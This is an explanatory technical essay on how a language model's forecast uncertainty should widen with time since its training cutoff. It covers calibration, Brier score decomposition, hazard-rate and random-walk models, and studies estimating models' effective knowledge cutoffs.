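# How language-model forecast uncertainty should grow with distance from the training cutoff

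## Training cutoffs, question dates and calibration

A large language model's training cutoff is the latest date covered by the text it was trained on. People ask the model about the world as it is months or years later, and about events that have not happened yet. An answer to such a question is in effect a forecast, even when it reads like a statement of fact, and a forecast from older information should usually carry more uncertainty. How much more depends on the question, since a country's finance minister may change after the cutoff but the boiling point of ethanol will not.

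Developers publish training cutoffs, but a single date is a simplification. Anthropic's *Models overview*, a guide for programmers using its Claude models, lists two dates for each model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data run through July 2025, but Anthropic describes the model's knowledge as most extensive and reliable only through January 2025. A model's effective cutoff for a subject is the date up to which it actually shows knowledge of that subject. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) describes research that often found effective cutoffs well before the dates developers claimed.

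Models stay in service long after their training data end. Some months have usually passed by release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, for example, gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for a model that reached customers in September. Models then stay in use because retraining is expensive and because software that depends on a model can break when the model changes. Anthropic advises developers to tie finished products to one specific model version for that second reason. OpenAI's *GPT-4o* page gives a cutoff of 1 October 2023, and OpenAI plans to shut down the last standard GPT-4o versions on 14 January 2027, more than three years and three months later. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists 30 November 2026 as the retirement date for Claude Sonnet 4.5, sixteen months after its training data end.

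### Four dates and the distances between them

Suppose that on 1 October 2026 a user asks GPT-6 Astra whether a certain finance minister will still be in office on 31 December. The user pastes in a few news articles, the newest from 24 September.

| Date | Event | Weeks since the training cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April 2026 | The training data end | 0 |
| 24 September 2026 | The newest article in the prompt appears | 21 |
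| 1 October 2026 | The user asks the question | 22 |
| 31 December 2026 | The answer becomes settled | 35 |

Elapsed time runs from the training cutoff to the date the question is asked, here 22 weeks. Lead time runs from that date to the date the answer is settled, here 13 weeks. The total distance is their sum, 35 weeks. A closed-book model, which has no search or documents, has to forecast across all 35 weeks.

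Retrieval means giving the model documents found when the question is asked. In the example, it moves the starting point of the forecast to 24 September. The model then lacks information about one week before the question instead of 22, and the forecast covers 14 weeks instead of 35. The lead time is still 13 weeks, because retrieval can't find documents that haven't been written yet. Retrieval also helps only where the documents are relevant to the question. A football report from 24 September adds no information about the minister's position, and a recent article can repeat old figures.

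Elapsed time and lead time bring different kinds of uncertainty. Events between April and October have already happened and can be looked up, but nobody yet knows what will happen between October and December. A closed-book answer has to allow for both. If the minister has some risk of losing the post each week (a hazard rate), 22 weeks of that risk have already passed by the time the user asks.

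Two forecasts with the same total distance can therefore pose different problems, depending on how that distance divides between elapsed time and lead time. If the user had asked on 7 May, the elapsed time would have been one week and the lead time 34 weeks. The closed-book forecast would have covered the same total distance, but retrieval could have shortened it by at most a week. A study that sorts questions only by how long after the cutoff they resolved measures total distance, so it cannot show whether elapsed time or lead time made the forecasts worse.

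### Calibration, the Brier score and base rates

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 percent chance, about 70 percent of them happen.

For example, a forecaster might answer twenty yes-or-no questions. She gives "yes" a 90 percent probability on ten of them, and seven turn out yes. She gives "yes" 20 percent on the other ten, and three turn out yes. Her probabilities miss the observed frequencies by 20 percentage points in the first group and 10 in the second. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size, so hers is 0.15. She is also overconfident, meaning that her probabilities are closer to certainty than her results justify. On average she is 85 percent sure of the answer she favours, but she is right on 14 of the 20 questions, or 70 percent.

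Ten questions are too few to judge calibration. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives a 90 percent chance to each of ten independent events will still see seven or fewer of them happen about 7 percent of the time. Supporting a claim about calibration takes hundreds of forecasts, or hundreds at each distance if the claim covers several distances from the training cutoff.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.9 adds 0.01 when the event happens and 0.81 when it does not. The twenty forecasts above average 0.235. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) notes that a forecaster should expect a worse score if she states any probability other than the one she believes.

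Whether 0.235 is a good score depends on the questions. The usual comparison is with the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen. Half of the twenty questions resolved yes, so forecasting 50 percent on every question would have scored 0.25, slightly worse than our forecaster. If only one question in ten had resolved yes, forecasting 10 percent on every question would have scored 0.09, and 0.10 would have been a poor score.

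In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) applied this yardstick to six language models. They drew 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and gave each model only the question. On questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while a constant forecast at the base rate scored about 0.216. The larger of two Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 0.210, which was not statistically distinguishable from the base rate. The smaller scored 0.234, which is worse than the base rate. The comparison slightly disadvantages the models because the base rate was calculated from the test questions, and nobody could have known it exactly in advance.

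### What the Brier score is made of

A single score mixes several things that matter separately here. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to take it apart, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the algebra in a few lines. Sort the forecasts into groups that share a stated probability. Let group $k$ hold a share $w_k$ of all forecasts, with stated probability $p_k$ and observed frequency $q_k$, and let $\bar{y}$ be the frequency of the event over the whole set. The average score inside one group is

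$$q_k(p_k-1)^2 + (1-q_k)p_k^2 = (p_k-q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k).$$

The term $(p_k-q_k)^2$ is the squared calibration gap. The term $q_k(1-q_k)$ is the variation in outcomes that remains inside the group, which no relabelling of the group can remove. Averaged over all groups, that remaining variation equals the variation in the whole set minus the variation between groups. The Brier score is therefore

$$B = R - D + U.$$

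Here the reliability, $R$, is the average squared calibration gap, $\sum_k w_k(p_k-q_k)^2$. The resolution, $D$, is the variation between groups, $\sum_k w_k(q_k-\bar{y})^2$. The outcome uncertainty, $U$, is the variation in the whole set, $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$.

Reliability is the penalty for miscalibration, so despite its name, a lower value is better. Resolution is the credit for putting events that happen often into different groups from events that happen seldom. Outcome uncertainty depends only on the questions. It equals the score of someone who always forecasts the base rate, and it is largest, at 0.25, when half the events happen.

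For the twenty forecasts, the sum is 0.025 − 0.040 + 0.250 = 0.235. The forecaster could remove the 0.025 reliability penalty by saying 70 percent where she now says 90, and 30 where she now says 20, which would require only her own track record. Raising the 0.040 resolution is harder because it requires better information about the individual questions. A forecast beats the base rate only when its resolution exceeds its reliability penalty, which is why a somewhat miscalibrated forecaster can still be worth consulting.

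### Calibration at every distance

Older information is worse at separating questions that will resolve yes from those that will resolve no, so resolution should fall as distance from the training cutoff grows. Reliability need not get worse. Suppose that half of all questions resolve yes at every distance. At a short distance, the available information sorts them into one group where 90 percent resolve yes and another where 10 percent do. At a middle distance, those rates are 70 and 30 percent. At a long distance, the information no longer helps, and both rates are 50 percent. Three forecasters would then score as follows, with the Brier score first and the ECE in brackets.

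| Forecaster | Short distance | Middle distance | Long distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers confidence in step with accuracy | 0.09 (0) | 0.21 (0) | 0.25 (0) |
| Says 90 or 10 percent at every distance | 0.09 (0) | 0.25 (0.20) | 0.41 (0.40) |
| Quotes the base rate, 50 percent, at every distance | 0.25 (0) | 0.25 (0) | 0.25 (0) |

Both forecasters lose accuracy at the same rate, which is not a fault in either, but only one lowers their confidence to match. The other keeps saying 90 or 10 percent, and at the middle distance this overconfidence makes their score no better than that of a forecaster with no information, even though they still have some. A language model forecasting beyond its cutoff should therefore be tested on whether its confidence falls as fast as its accuracy.

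The base-rate forecaster is well calibrated at any distance from the cutoff, but its forecasts provide almost no information about individual questions. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) gives a similar example from weather forecasting. It compares a system that uses only long-term averages with an ideal model of today's atmosphere, and finds that the two are equally calibrated and differ only in the information they use. A report of good calibration far from the cutoff is therefore incomplete without the resolution, or at least a comparison with the base rate.

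*The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) works through an example of forecasting with partial information. A quantity is the sum of two independent parts, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A forecaster who sees one part exactly should forecast that value with a variance of 1, to cover the hidden part. A forecaster who sees neither should forecast 0 with a variance of 2. A forecaster who sees one part through noise of variance $s$ should multiply the reading by $1/(1+s)$ and state a variance of $1 + s/(1+s)$. When $s$ is 0.5, the forecaster keeps two thirds of the reading and states a variance of 1.33. When $s$ is 4, the forecaster keeps a fifth and states a variance of 1.8. Stale information is not quite the same as noisy information, but it seems that a forecast based on it should likewise widen and move towards the base rate.

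A model's 90 percent forecast looks the same whether its information is current or out of date. Suppose a purchasing manager asks whether a tariff will still apply next spring and skips the backup plan because the model answers 90 percent. The manager expects to be wrong one time in ten, but at the middle distance in the table it happens three times in ten. Li and colleagues warn that users tend to trust calibrated-looking numbers more than their reliability warrants. Given a calibrated forecast of 70 percent, the manager would have looked for a backup plan or checked the news. Checking the news addresses uncertainty from the time between the training cutoff and the question, but only a backup plan addresses uncertainty from the time between the question and the outcome.

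Pohle found no sign of miscalibration in the average inflation and growth forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, but their performance dropped sharply between the current quarter and the next because they lost resolution. In the Bank of England's forecasts, resolution declined gradually towards zero as the horizon lengthened, after which miscalibration often rose.

For language models, Li and colleagues give one decomposition that straddles the cutoff, for Anthropic's Opus models.

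| Component | Resolved by the end of 2024 | Resolved from 30 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Outcome uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

The raw score improved on the later questions because their outcomes were more lopsided, which lowered the score by 0.018 regardless of the models' forecasts, and because calibration improved. Resolution fell, as expected for events outside the training data. The better score therefore does not mean that the models forecast unseen events better than events within their training data. The margins of error for reliability and for resolution overlap between the periods, so the changes in both are suggestive at best.

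The dividing date works fairly well for the Opus models, since only 51 of the questions resolved between their two listed cutoffs. But about 480 of the 1,152 later questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered had resolved before its own listed cutoff of January 2026, so the date works badly for that model. Li and colleagues also pool all the questions that resolved after the dividing date, so one that resolved a few weeks past a model's cutoff counts the same as one that resolved many months past it.

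## How fast uncertainty should grow

How fast a language model's confidence should fall depends on how much the missing months of news would usually change the answer. The law of total variance makes this exact for one question with a fixed date. The formulas for coaches, tariffs, prices and deadlines then require only an assumption about how each changes over time.

### One question, older and newer information

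Suppose two forecasters estimate the price of copper on 31 December 2026. Ann has information up to April. Ben has everything Ann has, plus the news up to September. Each of them states the average value of the price, $Y$, given what they know, which is the best forecast when the penalty is the squared error. Call Ann's forecast $m_A$ and her remaining variance $v_A$, and Ben's $m_B$ and $v_B$. In April nobody knows what Ben will forecast, but the law of total variance ties its expected values to Ann's:

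$$v_A = E[v_B] + E[(m_B-m_A)^2].$$

Neither term on the right can be negative, so Ben's variance is on average no larger than Ann's. Patton and Timmermann (2011), in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, derive the same inequality for forecast errors. When the target stays the same, the expected squared error of a good forecast cannot fall as the horizon lengthens. They also show that forecasts made from older information should vary less, because they stay closer to the long-run average.

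The last term in the equation gives the rate. Ann's extra uncertainty from missing the news between April and September equals the expected squared change that this news would have made to her forecast. Five missing months add almost no uncertainty to a question about a state capital, because news almost never changes the answer, but they add a good deal to a forecast of the copper price, which moves every day.

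For a yes-or-no question with probability $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, the same expression as the outcome uncertainty in the Brier score. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) illustrates the law with the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. Before the first toss, the probability is 25 percent and the variance is 0.1875. Heads on the first toss raises the probability to 50 percent and the variance to 0.25, while tails reduces both to zero. The average variance after the first toss is 0.125, and the reduction of 0.0625 is the square of the 25-point move in the probability ($0.25^2$).

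Heads therefore makes the forecaster less certain than before, even though she knows more. The law holds for averages, so a model with newer training data can rightly be less sure than its predecessor about a particular question, but it should not be less sure on average over many such questions.

Augenblick and Rabin use the equation as a test. On average, the sum of the squared changes in someone's probabilities over time should equal the uncertainty removed. When over three thousand people forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, the sum exceeded the uncertainty removed by about 20 percent. For sports prices on the betting exchange Betfair, the two quantities were close to equal after Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise. Past price movements in such a market could therefore serve as a rough measure of how fast uncertainty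 should grow on similar questions, while the movements of individual forecasters would overstate the rate.

The inequality assumes that forecasters use their information well. Patton and Timmermann construct a series in which each value depends weakly on the one before it and strongly on the one two steps back. If a forecaster uses only the latest value, the error variance is 75 percent of the series' variance one step ahead but only 28 percent two steps ahead. The shorter forecast is worse because it leaves out the second-latest value, the most useful one. If a model answered the same questions better with older information, that would likewise suggest that it was using the newer information badly.

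None of this holds between different questions. Patton and Timmermann give the example of the "Great Moderation", the drop in the volatility of the US economy around 1984. A forecast made in 1982 for growth in 1983 could well have had a larger expected error than one made the same year for 1985, because 1985 fell in the calmer period. In their stylised version, the standard deviation halves at the break, so the later date has a quarter of the error variance regardless of the forecast horizon. For similar reasons, questions that resolve two years after a model's cutoff can be easier than questions that resolve after two months. A clean comparison uses the same questions and changes only the information cutoff date.

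### States of affairs that can end

Many facts describe a state that lasts until some event ends it, such as a person holding a post or a law being in force. If the hazard rate is a constant $\lambda$ per year, the chance that the state has survived for $t$ years is

$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}.$$

A football coach might face a hazard rate of 0.5 a year, or an average of two years in the post. The chance that he is still there is 78 percent after six months, 61 percent after one year and 22 percent after three. His chance of leaving within the first year is therefore 39 percent, not 50, because the hazard applies only while he remains. The chance that he has left reaches 50 percent after about 17 months. If a state capital had a hazard rate of 0.001 a year, its chance of remaining the capital for three years would be 99.7 percent. A rule that reduced confidence in every stored fact by the same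 amount each month would be badly wrong for the coach, the capital or both.

The time $t$ runs from the last date for which the model has information about the coach. If the effective cutoff for news about his club comes six months before the stated cutoff, $t$ should include those six months.

Elapsed time and lead time enter this formula in the same way. Suppose the finance minister from the earlier example also has a hazard rate of 0.5 a year. A closed-book forecast covers 35 weeks and should give her a 71 percent chance of still being in office on 31 December. If an article from 24 September shows her in office, the forecast has to cover only 14 weeks, and the chance rises to 87 percent. If the article reports her resignation, the chance falls to nearly zero. The 71 percent was the right forecast for someone who did not know which article would appear.

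Forecasters rarely know the hazard rate exactly. Suppose half of all coaches have a hazard rate of 0.1 a year and the other half 0.9, and nothing distinguishes them at the start. If every coach had the average rate of 0.5, 22 percent would still be in their jobs after three years, but with this mix 40 percent are. Most of the high-rate coaches have left by then, and about 92 percent of those who remain belong to the low-rate half. The average hazard rate among the remaining coaches therefore falls over time, even though each coach's own rate stays constant.

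A gamma distribution is a convenient way to describe uncertainty about $\lambda$. With shape $a$ and rate $b$ its mean is $a/b$, and averaging the survival curve over it gives

$$S(t)=\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,\frac{b^a}{\Gamma(a)}\lambda^{a-1}e^{-b\lambda}\,d\lambda=\left(1+\frac{t}{b}\right)^{-a}.$$

This result also appears in research on why people discount delayed rewards. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considers the hazard rate, the risk per unit time that a promised reward will be lost. A known, constant hazard rate calls for exponential discounting, but if the rate is uncertain, the effective discount rate falls with delay. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gets the hyperbola $1/(1+kt)$ by averaging over suitable hazard rates, and the gamma formula produces it when $a=1$ and $k=1/b$.

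The more evidence there is about the rate, the closer the curve comes to an exponential. With $a=1$ and $b=2$, the average hazard is 0.5 and survival after three years is 40 percent. With $a=5$ and $b=10$, roughly what five departures in ten years would justify, the average hazard is still 0.5 but survival is 27 percent. Survival is higher in the first case only because we know less about how often coaches leave.

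Some states can also come back. A tariff may end and return, and a closed border crossing may reopen and close again. If the tariff ends at rate $\lambda$ when it is in force and returns at rate $\mu$ when it is not, the long-run share of time in force is $\pi=\mu/(\lambda+\mu)$. A tariff in force at the start has the following chance of being in force $t$ years later:

$$P(t)=\pi+(1-\pi)e^{-(\lambda+\mu)t}.$$

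The probability moves towards the base rate $\pi$ and stays there. The next table uses rates of $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0.25$ a year, so the base rate is one third.

| State at the start | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capital, hazard rate 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Coach, hazard rate known to be 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
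| Coach, hazard rate uncertain, average 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Tariff that can end and return | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

All the rows except the capital nearly agree at six months, so a forecaster can do well at short distances with a rough estimate of the hazard rate. After ten years, the same starting hazard leads to answers between 1 and 33 percent, depending on whether the rate is uncertain and whether the state can return. A practical correction can take its rates from how long each kind of fact typically lasts. A model unsure of today's date would also have to average each row over the dates it considers possible.

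Three years after its training cutoff, a model may still give the best available answer by naming the coach from its training data, because no other name might have even a 22 percent chance of being right. The model can keep giving the same name while lowering its confidence in it.

### Prices, costs and other quantities

Uncertainty about a quantity shows up as the width of the range around the forecast. How that width grows depends mainly on whether surprises have lasting effects.

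In a random walk, shocks have permanent effects. Each period's value equals the previous value plus an independent shock with variance $\sigma^2$. After $t$ periods, the sum of the shocks has variance $\sigma^2t$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{t}$, so the standard deviation doubles when the distance quadruples.

Exchange rates and share prices behave roughly like this. If the earlier user had asked GPT-6 Astra for an exchange rate on 31 December, a forecaster who knew the rate on the day of the question would have had to forecast 13 weeks ahead. A closed-book model would have had to forecast 35 weeks ahead, so its range should be about 1.64 times as wide ($\sqrt{35/13}$). If the model were given the rate from 24 September, its range would need to be only about 4 percent wider than the forecaster's.

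Many quantities also have a trend, and a forecaster has to estimate it from past data. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of 53 technologies in this way. They modelled the logarithm of each cost as a random walk with a steady drift. If a forecaster estimates the drift from $m$ past yearly changes, the estimate has a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. The forecast repeats that same error every year, so after $t$ years the error has grown to $t$ times its size and its variance to $t^2$ times. The total is

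$$\sigma^2\left(t+\frac{t^2}{m}\right).$$

The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. Farmer and Lafond's series often had only 15 or 20 points, so the squared term soon matters. They also allow for shocks that tend to go the same way in neighbouring years, which widens the errors further.

Other quantities return to a normal level, so shocks fade. For their simulations Patton and Timmermann use a simple series of this kind, fitted to quarterly US consumer price inflation, in which half of any deviation from the average survives into the next quarter. With that share written as $\phi$ and the overall variance of the series as $V$, the forecast error $h$ quarters ahead has a variance of

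$$V(1-\phi^{2h}).$$

With $\phi=0.5$, the error variance is 75 percent of $V$ after one quarter, 94 percent after two and 99.6 percent after four. By then the best forecast is close to the long-run average, and its range should be about as wide as the usual variation in the series.

Breitung and Knüppel (2017), in *How far can we forecast?*, use that ceiling to test how far ahead forecasts remain informative. They count a forecast as uninformative once its error variance is no smaller than the variance of the series itself. In the inflation example, a closed-book model two quarters past its cutoff has lost most of the advantage that recent figures gave it, so another year would barely widen the correct range. The loss of resolution that Pohle found in the Bank of England's forecasts fits this pattern.

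The table compares the three spreads as multiples of the size of one period's shock. The middle row uses a trend estimated from 16 past changes.

| Process | 1 period | 4 periods | 9 periods | 16 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, drift known | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Random walk, drift estimated | 1.03 | 2.24 | 3.75 | 5.66 |
| Mean-reverting series, $\phi=0.5$ | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

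One period ahead, all three ranges have nearly the same width, but 16 periods ahead, one is almost five times as wide as another. Choosing the wrong process therefore does little harm at first but a lot later, and there is often too little data to tell which process is right. Farmer and Lafond say that most of their series were much too short for the standard statistical tests to be effective.

Forecasters of technology costs had usually fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the cost and treated departures from it as temporary. If the line were known exactly, the spread of that forecast would be the same at every distance. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk with drift gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short horizons. This is reasonable evidence that the range around a technology's cost should widen with distance, but it is a poor guide to other quantities,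 such as an unemployment rate.

### Deadlines, schedules and seasons

Uncertainty can fall with distance, most clearly for questions of the form "Will it happen by this date?" With a constant hazard rate $\lambda$, the chance of yes is $1-e^{-\lambda T}$, where $T$ is the number of years from the last information to the deadline. At a rate of 0.5 a year, the chance is 22 percent for a deadline six months away (variance 0.17), 39 percent at one year (0.24), 78 percent at three years (0.17) and 99 percent at ten (0.01). The variance peaks when the chance reaches 50 percent, then falls because a later deadline gives the event more time to happen, making yes more certain.

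This is consistent with the law of total variance, because each deadline makes a new question. The law applies to a fixed question, such as whether the coach will still be in post three years from now. Today the chance of that is 22 percent and the variance is 0.17. There is a 37 percent chance that he will still be there in two years, and a forecaster who sees this should then give him a 61 percent chance of surviving the last year, with a variance of 0.24. If he has left by then, the variance is zero. The average of these two variances, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.09, so the later information reduces uncertainty on average, as the law requires.

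An uncertain hazard rate moves the peak further out. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) describes a way to forecast such events from a short record. Laplace's rule estimates the chance of success in the next trial as $(S+1)/(N+2)$ after $S$ successes in $N$ trials. For events in continuous time, the estimate depends on how long a trial lasts. After ten years without an earthquake, the rule gives a 67 percent chance of another quiet decade if each trial lasts a decade, but 52 percent if each trial lasts a year. Sevilla and Erdil instead start from a distribution over hazard rates that does not depend on the unit of time. Updating it on $S$ events in $T$ years gives a gamma distribution, and the chance of no event in the next $t$ years becomes $(1+t/T)^{-S}$.

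In July 2022 they used the approach to estimate the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in Chile before 2030. The last three had occurred in 2010, 2014 and 2015. The 2010 earthquake marks the start of the period and isn't counted, which leaves two events in about 12 years. The deadline was 7.5 years away, so the chance of no earthquake is $(12/19.5)^2$, or 38 percent, and the chance of at least one is 62 percent. On the same assumptions, the variance would have been largest for a deadline about five years away. For a deadline in 2050, the chance of at least one would have been 91 percent, with much less uncertainty.

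The choice of starting distribution still matters when events are few. Sevilla and Erdil generally recommend adding one imaginary event to the count, but their Chile calculation leaves it out. Including it would reduce the chance of no earthquake from 38 to 23 percent. With 14 earthquakes since 1906, the extra event would reduce their estimate only from 44 to about 42 percent.

Some events may never happen. A bill, for example, may have only a 40 percent chance of ever passing. As the deadline moves further away, the probability that the bill passes in time levels off at 40 percent, and the uncertainty never falls. A forecaster who applied a constant hazard rate would instead become more and more confident that it would pass. Rethink Priorities found that users of the forecasting sites PredictionBook and Metaculus overestimated the chance that questions would resolve yes, and that the bias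 seemed to grow with the time to resolution. These users may have misjudged how fast the chance of an event accumulates, but the finding does not show what caused the bias.

If an event has a hazard rate of 0.5 a year, a closed-book model should give a 29 percent chance that it occurs between the model's cutoff and a deadline 35 weeks later. Someone who knows that the event had not happened by week 21 should give 13 percent, and someone who knows that it had should give 100 percent. Without this news, a model's forecasts will therefore look too high on most such deadline questions and far too low on a few, even if they are well calibrated overall.

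A trend can make a yes-or-no question easier to answer at long range even as the quantity itself becomes harder to predict. Suppose a technology's cost falls by about 10 percent a year, with yearly shocks of about 15 percent, and the forecaster estimates the trend from 16 yearly changes. The chance that the cost is higher than today is 26 percent after one year but only 3 percent after 16 years. By then the range of possible costs is more than five times as wide, but its middle is well below today's cost. In 2015, Farmer and Lafond estimated only about a 5 percent chance that solar modules would cost as much in 2030 as they had in 2013.

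Scheduled events make uncertainty rise in steps. Suppose the finance minister has a hazard rate of only 0.1 a year between elections, and an election 30 weeks after the cutoff has an even chance of replacing her. Her chance of still being in office is 95 percent in week 29 and 47 percent in week 31. A constant hazard rate that gives the same probability after a year would put these at 64 and 62 percent, far too low just before the election and too high just after it. For a question like this, whether the forecast period includes the election matters much more than how many weeks it covers. The training data often includes the election date, even though it doesn't include the result.

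Seasonal series can become more predictable again further into the future. *DeepAR* (Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus, 2017) describes an early system that learned such a pattern, a neural network developed at Amazon to forecast sales. The researchers trained the network, which is not a language model, on the sales histories of many products together. At each step, it outputs a probability distribution for the next week's sales, draws a value at random from that distribution, and feeds the value back in as if it were real. Repeating these steps produces a simulated future, and 200 such futures show how widely sales might vary in any later week.

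Salinas and colleagues used DeepAR to forecast 52 weeks of sales, starting in September 2014, for about 535,000 Amazon products. An earlier method they compared it with assumed that uncertainty would grow in a straight line. DeepAR's uncertainty also grew overall, but it rose in the fourth quarter and fell shortly afterwards. A forecast for late January could therefore have a narrower range than one for Christmas week, even though January was further ahead. The evidence for this pattern is a chart of the forecasts summed over all the products, and the researchers describe the higher holiday uncertainty as plausible. In a separate check on a subset of the products, DeepAR was better calibrated overall than the straight-line method.

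They also tested whether it mattered that errors in nearby weeks tend to be correlated. They shuffled the simulated values within each week, which left every weekly forecast unchanged but removed the correlation between weeks. Forecasts of total sales over nine weeks became less well calibrated. A forecast of a total or an average over several months therefore needs its own range, because the weekly ranges alone do not determine its width.

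### Events nobody foresaw

The formulas so far cover kinds of change that a forecaster can name in advance. Wars, bankruptcies, new laws and technical breakthroughs also occur, and a forecaster can often say only that something large might happen. A simple way to allow for them is to add rare jumps to the ordinary shocks.

Suppose that, without a crisis, a currency's change over the next year has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Suppose also that there is a 5 percent chance of a crisis, which would lower the result by 40 points.

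| Change after one year, in percentage points | Without the crisis risk | With the crisis risk |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0 | −0.7 |
| Middle half of outcomes | −6.7 to 6.7 | −8.0 to 6.3 |
| Worst 5 percent | Below −16 | Below −26 |
| Worst 1 percent | Below −23 | Below −48 |

The best single forecast, the median, hardly moves because 95 percent of the possible outcomes involve no crisis. Only the extreme ranges need a large correction. The worst 1 percent of outcomes are almost all crises, so the boundary of that range moves by 25 points.

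A forecaster who allowed for unforeseen events by widening the whole bell curve would overstate the uncertainty in ordinary years and understate the risk of disasters. A normal distribution with the same average and standard deviation as the crisis version would put the boundary of the worst 1 percent at −33, which is too mild, and would spread the middle half of outcomes over 18 points instead of 14.

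If such crises arrive at a constant rate of 0.05 a year, the chance of at least one is 14 percent within three years of the cutoff and 39 percent within ten. After about 14 years, at least one crisis is more likely than not, and crises then affect the middle of the forecast distribution as well as its tails. People usually use a language model within months or a few years of its cutoff, when most of the correction belongs in the tails.

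On yes-or-no questions, the possibility of unforeseen events limits how confident a forecaster should be. A model may have no specific reason to expect a treaty or a company's name to change, but a 99.9 percent probability of no change allows for only one surprise in a thousand such cases. The maximum confidence should fall with distance from the training cutoff, since each additional month gives something unforeseen another chance to happen.

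Past forecast errors are one way to set the size of this allowance. Farmer and Lafond did not model sudden breaks in cost trends separately, but the errors they measured across all 53 technologies include the effects of the breaks that occurred. They concluded that breaks were not large and common enough to make forecasting useless. This conclusion about technology costs may not carry over to politics, where one event can change many answers at once and a few decades of data contain few comparable cases.

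When an event has never occurred in the record, Sevilla and Erdil estimate its chance over the next $t$ years as $t/(T+t)$, where $T$ is the number of years observed. After fifty years without a case, the estimate is 2 percent for the next year and 5.7 percent for the next three. They warn that the rule works poorly when the record is short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait. For example, it would give a two-year-old constitution a 33 percent chance of collapse within the next year, and the survival record of other constitutions would be a much better guide.

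## Where a model places the present

A closed-book model can allow for the time since its training data ended only if it can estimate that time roughly correctly. The estimate depends on the date of the question and the model's effective cutoff for the subject. The prompt can supply the date, but the effective cutoff is harder to find.

### Finding the effective cutoff

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, estimated effective cutoffs by checking which version of a text a model predicts best. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023. For each version they measured the model's perplexity, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the words that come next. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. This minimum is often shallow, so they advise treating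 the cutoff as a range of dates.

Three of the models were trained only on the Pile, a public text collection with a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, and their perplexity was lowest on text from that month. Another model, RedPajama, was trained on data that included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but its perplexity was lowest on text from mid-2019, almost four years earlier.

Cheng and colleagues traced the gap to two causes. First, most developers train on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and a crawl made in 2023 contains many copies of Wikipedia text dating back as far as 2016. Second, developers' deduplication software misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. Old versions can therefore appear many times in the training data, while the newest usually appears once. More than 80 percent of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data came from versions older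 than 2023. The Pile's developers had deliberately included their Wikipedia copy three times, and a model trained without those repeats had an earlier effective cutoff. Ai2 points out that Cheng's team could confirm these causes only for models with public training data.

The perplexity method finds the version of a page that dominates the training data, which may be older than the latest news the model has seen. RedPajama, for example, may well contain some facts from 2022. The older date still matters for a forecast, because the model may answer a question about a football coach from the 2019 version of the page. At a hazard rate of 0.5 a year, a coach who held the job in mid-2019 had only about a 15 percent chance of still holding it in March 2023.

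In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tested knowledge of events directly, which also works for models with private training data. They selected 1,713 questions from news reports between 2021 and 2025, about seven for each week. One question was who died in a shooting outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. A second language model graded the answers from 0 to 2, and its grades closely matched those of two human graders. The researchers then used a statistical procedure to look for dates when the average grade dropped.

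The grades for xAI's Grok-4 stayed high until November 2024, its declared cutoff, and then fell sharply. The grades for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which has a declared cutoff of January 2025, declined in steps.

| Date of the events | Average grade for Claude Sonnet 4 | Questions it declined to answer |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 to February 2023 | 1.25 | 29% |
| February 2023 to December 2024 | 0.93 | 47% |
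| After December 2024 | 0.05 | 95% |

Google's Gemma 3 27B also had two drops, in February 2023 and May 2024, and Mixtral 8x22B had three. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that these partial cutoffs may mark the ends of different training phases. But at least 13 of their 35 models show a drop in February 2023, including models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral and Amazon, and it seems unlikely that so many companies ended a training phase in the same month. The questions may have become harder from that point, or the web data these companies share may have become thinner. The date of the last drop varies much more between models, so it is probably the better guide to where a model's knowledge ends. Even that date is uncertain, because the prompt told models to write "I don't know" when they lacked an answer, and a model trained to decline questions about recent events may have learned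 more about them than its answers show.

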